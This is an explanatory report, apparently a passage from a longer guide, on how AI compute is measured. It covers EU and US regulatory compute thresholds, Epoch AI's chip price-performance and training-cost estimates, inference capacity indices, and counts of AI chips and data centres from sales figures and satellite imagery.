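**Later versions.** The EU guidelines treat a developer's own later versions of a model as the same model, however much compute they take, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. Nvidia used far less than that to make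 Llama-Nemotron Ultra, so it would not be responsible for a new model under this rule. Epoch AI's database still puts Llama-Nemotron Ultra well above 10^25 FLOP because it includes the base model's compute.

American rules are different. California counts compute from later retraining towards the total, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese article on the EU's requests for information. A model could start below the 10^26 threshold and exceed it through reinforcement learning.

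The AI Act covers models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Epoch AI's 33 models include four from Chinese companies and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and some of these may never have been on the EU market. Crowell & Moring point out that the American state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, which in practice means nearly every major developer.

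Developers who put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every model on Epoch AI's list had been released or announced by the 2025 date, so most of them have the later deadline. The list lacks most of the models that are now subject to full enforcement.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU guidelines depends partly on what it can do. A speech transcription model does not count, even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, while a smaller model with a wide range of abilities can. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators would count, but the guidelines published later that year include text-to-video models, so Sora and Veo would probably qualify.

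In California and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and no compute dataset can identify those companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to settle in carrying out its law.

Epoch AI can only count models that are publicly known. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines support this when a company's internal use of a model is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights. Huxiu's article describes a gap, because the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If companies keep more of their strongest models in-house, the number of models the Act covers will depend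 partly on how the courts resolve this.

Developers report their own models. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that a model will pass it. The Commission can accept a developer's argument that a model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A legal list may therefore leave out models above 10^25 FLOP and include models below it.

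Developers can use their own training logs, so the Commission's figures should be more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates, but few are public so far. According to Huxiu, the August 2026 requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. That list would show which models Epoch AI had missed, but not how much compute they used.

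## How is the price-performance of AI hardware measured?

Developers can train larger models by spending more or by getting more computation per dollar. Price-performance measures computation per dollar, usually as a chip's peak speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. Speed and price can each be measured in several ways, so Epoch AI's estimates of how long price-performance takes to double range from under two years to about three.

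### The hardware database

Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) offers a table of chips as a file that staff update daily. They started with the chips that developers had used to train notable models, then added others clearly built for machine learning. They take the specifications from manufacturers' datasheets and most launch prices from news reports and price archives. Many cells are empty because the datasheets omit some details.

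In its guide to the fields, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's A100 as the example. The main entries are:

| Field | Nvidia A100 (40 GB version) |
|---|---|
| Release date (first available to rent, use or buy) | 14 May 2020 |
| Release price, in dollars of the time | $15,000 |
| 32-bit speed, general circuits | 19 trillion FLOP/s |
| 32-bit speed, tensor cores | 160 trillion FLOP/s |
| 16-bit speed, tensor cores | 310 trillion FLOP/s |
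| 8-bit speed (integers) | 620 trillion operations per second |
| Memory | 40 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 terabytes per second |
| Link to chips in the same server | 600 gigabytes per second |
| Link to other servers | 200 gigabits per second |
| Maximum power | 400 watts |

Tensor cores, which chip makers began adding in 2017, are circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The 32-bit figure for tensor cores is so much higher partly because it uses a format that stores fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers.

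Two further fields each summarize these speeds in one number. The first is the highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more. The second, total processing performance, is the largest product of a format's speed and its number of bits. For the A100, this is 620 trillion × 8, or 5.0 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. Both fields use the A100's 8-bit integer speed, although developers mostly trained models on it in 16-bit formats.

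### One comparison, several answers

Nvidia released the H100, the A100's successor, in October 2022. Nvidia publishes no list price for it, but resellers charged roughly $25,000 to $40,000 in 2023, so $30,000 is a reasonable starting point. The table gives price-performance in billions of FLOP/s per dollar.

| Assumptions | A100 | H100 | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general circuits | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 times |
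| 16-bit, tensor cores | 21 | 33 | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit | 42 | 66 | 1.6 times |
| 16-bit, H100 at $25,000 | 21 | 40 | 1.9 times |
| 16-bit, H100 at $40,000 | 21 | 25 | 1.2 times |
| 16-bit, A100 price in 2022 dollars | 18 | 33 | 1.8 times |

The number format changes the A100's price-performance 32-fold, but it hardly affects the comparison between the A100 and the H100 if both are measured in the same format. Mixing formats can make the difference look larger than it is. The H100 in 8-bit appears to have 3.2 times the price-performance of the A100 in 16-bit, but the change of format alone doubles the figure.

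The choice of number format affects a comparison more when one chip is older. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, has no tensor cores. The A100 is only 1.8 times as fast as the P100 in 32-bit arithmetic on general circuits, but nearly 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores.

Price is a bigger source of uncertainty for this pair. The H100 improves on the A100's price-performance by about 30% a year if it costs $25,000, but by only 7% if it costs $40,000. Epoch AI's release prices ignore bulk discounts, which companies buying tens of thousands of chips surely get. Adjusting for inflation makes the improvement larger, because US consumer prices rose about 16% between the two releases, which puts the A100's price at about $17,400 in 2022 dollars.

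For rented hardware, price-performance is measured in FLOP per dollar. At $2 an hour, an H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. An A100 is better value only if it rents for less than about 63 cents an hour. Rental prices change every month with supply and demand, while a release price is fixed, so a chip's rental price-performance can get worse during a shortage.

Price-performance also depends on what counts as the hardware. For one analysis of leading data centre chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, to include the rest of the server and the links between chips. Nvidia launched its A100 server at $199,000, or about $24,900 per chip, which is 1.7 times the price of the chip alone.

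### Epoch AI's successive estimates

Epoch AI's first study of price-performance, in 2022, covered all kinds of graphics cards, including gaming cards. Its later studies focus on AI chips.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 years (95% interval 2.2 to 2.7) |
| 2022 | The 57 fastest GPUs of their time | Same | 3.0 years (2.5 to 3.5) |
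| 2022 | 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning | Same | 2.1 years (1.5 to 3.1) |
| 2023 | Machine learning GPUs | Same | 2.1 years |
| 2024 | Leading data centre GPUs | Speed per dollar of server cost, after inflation | About 2.6 years (30% a year) |
| Newest | P100 (2016) against GB300 (2025) | Bit-operations per second per dollar, after inflation | About 1.7 years |

The 2023 study drew on 47 machine learning accelerators, according to a summary of its results, *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025). The study also found that memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

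The last row comes from a comparison by Epoch AI. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is growth of about 49% a year over nine years.

#### Why the doubling times differ

Much of the spread in the 2022 figures may be noise. The interval for the 26 machine learning GPUs contains the estimates for both other samples, so that study alone can't show that AI chips improved faster than graphics cards in general. The result for the fastest cards is easier to explain. Buyers pay a premium for the top model in any range, so the price-performance of these cards reflects that premium as well as the technology.

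A good part of the newest figure is due to the number format. Counting bit-operations uses the GB300's 4-bit speed, and the P100 has no 4-bit mode. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 117 times as fast as the P100, and so has only about 21 times the performance per dollar. That is growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, almost the same as the result for machine learning GPUs in 2023. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) instead charts 32-bit speed throughout, with a warning that AI developers usually train in faster, lower-precision formats.

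Both measures are reasonable. A 32-bit series compares hardware using the same number format across two decades, but it leaves out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which have been among the main reasons that training got cheaper. A bit-operation series includes those gains but assumes that developers can use the shortest format, which is often true when they run a finished model and less often when they train one.

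The same issue affects estimates of speed alone. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36% a year in 16-bit operations and a similar rate in 32-bit. When Epoch AI launched the hardware database, it estimated growth of about 20% a year in raw operations per second, before gains from tensor cores and reduced precision. The two estimates presumably use different samples, since otherwise the 32-bit rate and the 20% figure should be closer.

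Most of these studies also give every chip model equal weight, although buyers purchase some more than others. The best value in Epoch AI's newest data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about eleven times what the A100 offered at its release price. The average across purchases is lower because most spending goes to Nvidia, whose high margins make its chips worse value than some custom ones. Epoch AI calculates this purchase-weighted average for each quarter since 2023 from its chip sales data. The average is a better measure than the best available chip of what companies get for their money, but a worse measure of what the technology can do.

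Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model of fixed ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of ability. Chips improve by 30 to 50% a year, which explains only a small part of that decline.

### From chip prices to training costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training up to 45 frontier models in three ways. The main approach adds the hardware's depreciation to the cost of its electricity. The second replaces both with the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. The third also counts staff costs and covers only four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

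The main approach depends directly on price-performance. A developer uses a cluster for years, so Cottier and colleagues charge each run only for the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that chips lose value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, by a factor of about 1.38 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.1 years. The calculation has two steps:

value at start = purchase price × 1.38^(−years since release)

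hardware cost = value at start × chip-years used × 0.32

The 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38, the rate at which value is falling at any moment.

To train Llama 2-70B, for example, Meta used 1.72 million A100-hours, or 196 chip-years. Servers and networking roughly double the price per chip, from $15,000 to $30,000. Meta started training in early 2023, about 2.7 years after the A100's release, when the hardware was worth 1 / 2.4 of its original price, or about $12,600 per chip. The hardware cost is 12,600 × 196 × 0.32, or about $0.8 million. The chips and the building around them drew about 0.8 megawatts for 1,728 hours, which adds $0.1 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $0.9 million is a little below the $1.1 million in Epoch AI's database, and inflation since 2020 would account for most of the difference.

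If chips lost value by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 1.38, the result would barely change, because the A100s would have been worth less when Meta started the run but would have lost value faster during it. For a run on brand-new chips, whose starting value would be the same, the hardware cost would be about a quarter higher.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine and a half months. They estimated that hardware and electricity cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. Estimates based on cloud prices were roughly twice as high, because cloud companies charge for their overheads and profit, but they grew at a similar rate.

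For the models with a full breakdown, chips and staff were the largest expenses, each in the tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff costs, including the value of employees' shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total. Other server parts made up 15 to 22%, networking between servers 9 to 13%, and electricity 2 to 6%. Staff costs are the least certain part of the estimate, because developers rarely say how much of their time contributors spent on a model, and share prices at private companies are hard to estimate.

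Training compute for frontier models has grown an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, faster than its cost, so a dollar bought about 1.75 times as much training compute each year. That is well above the 1.38 times expected from chip prices. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but higher utilization probably explains some of the gap. The move from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores, which 32-bit price-performance figures leave out, probably explains more.

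#### Costs since 2024

Cottier and colleagues calculated that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 (July 2025) cost $490 million to train, about 12 times the figure for GPT-4. That implies growth of 2.9 times a year, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have reached only about $310 million. Grok 4 is a single model with uncertain chip-hours, so it is weak evidence that costs are accelerating.

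Spending by whole companies has grown faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though most of that money doesn't go to final training runs.

### Why peak speed says little about running a model

Training keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits fairly busy, so peak FLOP/s, corrected for utilization, is a workable measure. During inference (running a finished model), a chip may instead spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, and then faster arithmetic doesn't help.

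Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For every token they must read the model's parameters out of memory again, along with stored data about the conversation so far. Epoch AI assumes that arithmetic and data movement happen in parallel, so the slower one sets the pace:

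time = max(time to compute, time to move data)

Epoch AI worked through this for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack reads memory at 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. The chips can answer many requests together and share that pass among them. For a batch of *B* requests, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the totals are about:

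- computing: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The compute and memory limits are equal at 869 requests, and with fewer requests memory bandwidth is the limit. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 50% more FLOP/s than the GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, so in this model it would generate tokens no faster for a small batch. A buyer who compared the racks by FLOP/s per dollar would miss this.

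Epoch AI compared the model's estimates with 111 test runs of the related Kimi K2.5 and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The 30% figure also reflects the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the model doesn't represent separately. Correcting for these losses cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

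### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI next added communication between chips, among other things. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026. The index builds on earlier theory at Epoch AI, such as *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), which modelled how limits on arithmetic, memory and networks force a trade-off between cheap tokens and fast ones.

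The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, relative to a GB300. By this measure, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks over many steps, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit FLOP/s. Links between chips also have a large effect on capacity. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although the silicon is the same.

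The choice between FLOP/s and agentic capacity affects measured price-performance more than any choice of number format. If a GB300 cost twice as much as an H100, it would provide only 25% more FLOP/s per dollar but more than 12 times the agentic capacity per dollar.

Older chips also count for less under the index. A million H100s are equivalent to 400,000 GB300s by 8-bit speed but only 40,000 by the index. Adding new chips to a stock of old ones therefore raises the total much faster by the index than in FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

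The 4.6 figure is modelled and depends on the workload. Someone who mostly sends short questions to a small model would see a smaller advantage from the newest chips. In Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 cut the output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. In the same calculation, inference capacity grew 3.4 times a year, the same rate as computing capacity, even though memory bandwidth grew 4.1 times a year. The calculation covered only GB200 and GB300 chips in racks of 72, so it left out the replacement of older, smaller systems, which probably accounts for much of the extra growth in the November figure.

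Measurements by others suggest that the gap between generations is real. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can handle at once while responding fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. This 41-fold difference is larger than the 25-fold difference Epoch AI found against the weaker H100. Per megawatt, the advantage is about 24-fold. The test uses a different model and different speed targets, so it can't confirm Epoch AI's figure, but it makes a tenfold gap between FLOP/s and useful capacity believable.

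Even a measured throughput means little without the test conditions. Nexithon Technologies describes results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published on 23 November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens a second in total, and each user got 161 a second.

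Software and storage matter too. In a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius, also reported by Nexithon Technologies, a server with eight B300 chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when it had shared storage for earlier parts of each conversation. Without that storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. The chips were identical in both tests, so an index that rates chips would give both setups the same score.

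## How are the world's AI chips, clusters and data centres counted?

To work out how much computing power the world has, Epoch AI needs to know how many chips there are as well as how much each can do. Most companies keep their chip numbers secret, so Epoch AI's staff count in two ways. In one, they work out chip sales from company revenue and then divide the chips among owners and users. In the other, they start from physical sites, which they find through news reports, building permits and satellite images.

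### Counting chips from revenue

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in revenue from AI computing hardware in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI assumes that 1 to 5% of this was software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price. It assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the newer GB200.

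Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allowed a rare check of Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the later Blackwell generation, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell chip as two, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.5 million implied by Huang's figures.

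The Hopper figure was not a fully independent test, though. According to Epoch AI's changelog for the sales data, staff fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. The corrected model estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so staff raised their price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its earlier level. The Blackwell figure, which is 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

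#### Example: Google's TPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Google doesn't publish how many it buys, so Epoch AI's staff estimate the number from Broadcom's accounts. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

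The table works through a rough version of this estimate. The revenue figure comes from Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). The other inputs are Epoch AI's published figures, mostly for slightly earlier periods.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | Company report for its third fiscal quarter | $16.7 billion |
| Custom AI processors only, without networking chips | About 65%, from Broadcom's remarks in 2025 | $10.9 billion |
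| Google's part of that | 78%, a forecast for 2026 by the bank HSBC | $8.5 billion |
| Number of chips | About $12,000 for a TPUv7 | 710,000 chips |
| Computing power | 2.3 H100-equivalents per TPUv7 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents |

The price is an estimate. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPUv7's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, which comes to between $4,600 and $5,500, and then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI's full price range, $9,800 to $14,700, would put the count in the table between 580,000 and 860,000 chips.

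The rough result is 11% below Somala and You's chip count and about 20% below their figure for computing power. Their totals work out to about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, so they probably assume that some chips were faster than the TPUv7. The 78% share may also be too low, because Broadcom was due to start selling TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, in 2026.

#### Designers with less evidence

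AMD rarely reports its AI chips separately from its other data centre products, though it has said that they earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' counts, which disagree. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, equal to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's figures, which include more of the older, slower chips, would come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents.

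The dataset now also covers Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent in computing power to about 29,000 H100s. The dataset leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Staff think the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because they would expect to have heard of a company that had reached AMD's scale.

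According to Epoch AI, most of the sales estimates have intervals of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Its components dataset provides separate evidence, since the number of chips shipped cannot exceed the number packaged.

### From chips to owners and users

Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI (2026) uses analysts' estimates to divide those purchases among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then adjusts the split slightly to fit each company's capital spending. Google and Amazon also own many chips they designed themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies held around 71% of global AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

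The five companies' combined share is more reliable than any one company's. If analysts credit Meta with chips that Microsoft bought, both companies' figures are wrong but the total for the five is unchanged. A single company's total combines errors in the sales figure and in the company's share. If each could be off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the company's total could be off by a factor of nearly 1.8.

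Most leading developers rent their chips, so working out who uses them takes another step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts research, training and inference as use. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic, which had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

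### Counting clusters from public reports

Epoch AI's older count from below is its list of GPU clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used more than 500 of them, dating from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI summarised the main results:

- The computing performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year, or doubled about every nine months.
- Their hardware cost and power needs doubled roughly every year. If that continued, the largest cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
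- Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025.
- The United States had about 75% of it and China 15%.

The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, so the last two results describe the clusters that staff had found. The split between countries is especially sensitive to missing clusters. If staff had been half as likely to find a Chinese cluster as one anywhere else, China's true share would have been about 26% and America's about 65%. Growth among the largest clusters is probably more reliable, because they are harder to hide. The country shares also describe where the chips are, which may not be where their users are, because many of these clusters rent their capacity to users abroad.

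### Measuring data centres from space

The data centre database, which has replaced the cluster list, relies more on physical evidence. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Staff also look for rows of backup generators and for the substation that connects the site to the grid. Permits for the diesel generators often list their capacity, which can show how much power the owner plans to use.

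From the type, number and size of the cooling units, Epoch AI estimates IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Staff then convert power into chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The cooling model estimates the towers' total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling by standard industry conversions.

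Epoch's staff usually don't know which chips a data centre building contains. They use the chip ownership data to see what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened, and assume it contains those chips.

#### Example: Huawei's Horinger site

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It excludes the campus's North zone, where the buildings have too little cooling for modern AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives details for each remaining building.

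| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four buildings | Cooling towers and chillers in satellite images | 286 megawatts |
| Allowance for empty racks | Reported occupancy of 76% in the surrounding district | About 216 megawatts |
| Three buildings running by August 2026 | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | 170 megawatts |
| Chips | Huawei's sales four months before each building opened | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
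| Computing power | About 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C | 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000) |

The moving fans appear as coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Staff expect the fourth building to open in December 2026.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, which they call the largest AI data centre in the world. If the Colossus 2 estimate is treated as exact, Horinger's interval runs from about 3% to 13%. The estimate also depends heavily on the 76% occupancy figure, which describes the district and may not fit Huawei's own buildings. With full racks, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 10% of Colossus 2's computing power.

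Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Cottier and Bye name two others that may match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives one of them 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger but still only 11% of Colossus 2. VNET's site could reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, while Epoch AI projects only 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028, so the gap between the largest Chinese and American sites may close faster than the projection for Horinger alone suggests.

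#### How large the errors are

The real capacity of a cooling unit can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. But where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that figure. Staff had tuned the model partly on those figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

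Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several sources for one site helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's staff had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

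### Where the two counts meet

When Epoch AI launched the data centre database, its 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the computing power in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

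The two counts cannot fully check each other because they share data. The sales count supplies both the world total behind the 46% and the chip types for most sites. Cottier and Bye point out that the Horinger site would have used 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. That share is plausible, but an estimate three times as high would also have passed this check.

Using data centre counts to fill gaps in chip sales data can lead to large errors, as it did with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI had no good sales figures for Trainium2, so its staff started from two large campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic and scaled up to a total of 2.5 million chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure, outside the usual interval of 1.5 times, and Epoch AI corrected it in March.

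Epoch AI's staff may have erred by assuming that Amazon had many more chips outside these campuses. They put the campuses at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be roughly three quarters of Amazon's total. Evidence from chip production would have been a better guide. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used orders for chip packaging to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 or so that Amazon probably received in 2024 gives 1.4 million.

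Company statements have therefore been the most useful check on both counts, but there are few of them. One offers a loose check on Epoch AI's assumption that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including the chips, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* mentions $35 billion in financing for a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic, but doesn't specify which costs the money covers.

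### What the counts miss

Many data centres below 100 megawatts get no news coverage, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model can't measure them. Public lists of data centres don't fill the gap because they vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

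China's data centres are even harder to count. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted building by building and found over 24 gigawatts at more than 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centres, so they don't measure either country's AI computing capacity.

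Even when Epoch's staff know the size of a leased building, they may not know who is using it, because contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret. This affects estimates of each developer's computing power but not the world total.

The sales total includes chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia recorded the revenue, but the data probably list them under the wrong owner and country. The satellite method doesn't help much. If Epoch's staff assume that a Chinese building contains Huawei chips when it contains smuggled Nvidia ones, they will probably underestimate its computing power.

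**Idle and retired chips.** The sales data include chips from delivery, before they are installed, and don't subtract chips that have worn out or that owners have switched off. Epoch AI thinks AI chips last three to six years, so some from 2022 may be out of use. This hardly changes the total for now, because about half of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold during that year.

### Which data centre is the largest?

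The answer has changed several times a year. The table shows the record holders in Epoch AI's data from June 2026.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
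| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |

Some of these leads are far too small to trust. Prometheus passed New Carlisle in February by about 4%, but either estimate could easily have been off by 20% or more. Even definite changes take time to reach every page of Epoch AI's website. In September 2026, an overview there still listed New Carlisle as the largest known site, with 700,000 H100-equivalents. In November, Cottier and Bye named Colossus 2 the largest, but it may soon be overtaken. The June data projected that Prometheus, Stargate Abilene and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would all reach about 1 million H100-equivalents by mid-November.

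The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings into one site if they share a hardware owner or operator, usually when they are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A site without fast links between its buildings could therefore rank first and still be unable to train one model across all its chips. Ranking sites by the Inference Performance Index instead of H100-equivalents would favour those with the newest chips.

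The June data includes a row labelled "TEST for cooling quantities" that has the same dates and figures as Google's Omaha site. A total that includes this row counts Omaha twice.

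## How much training data exists, and when might it run out?

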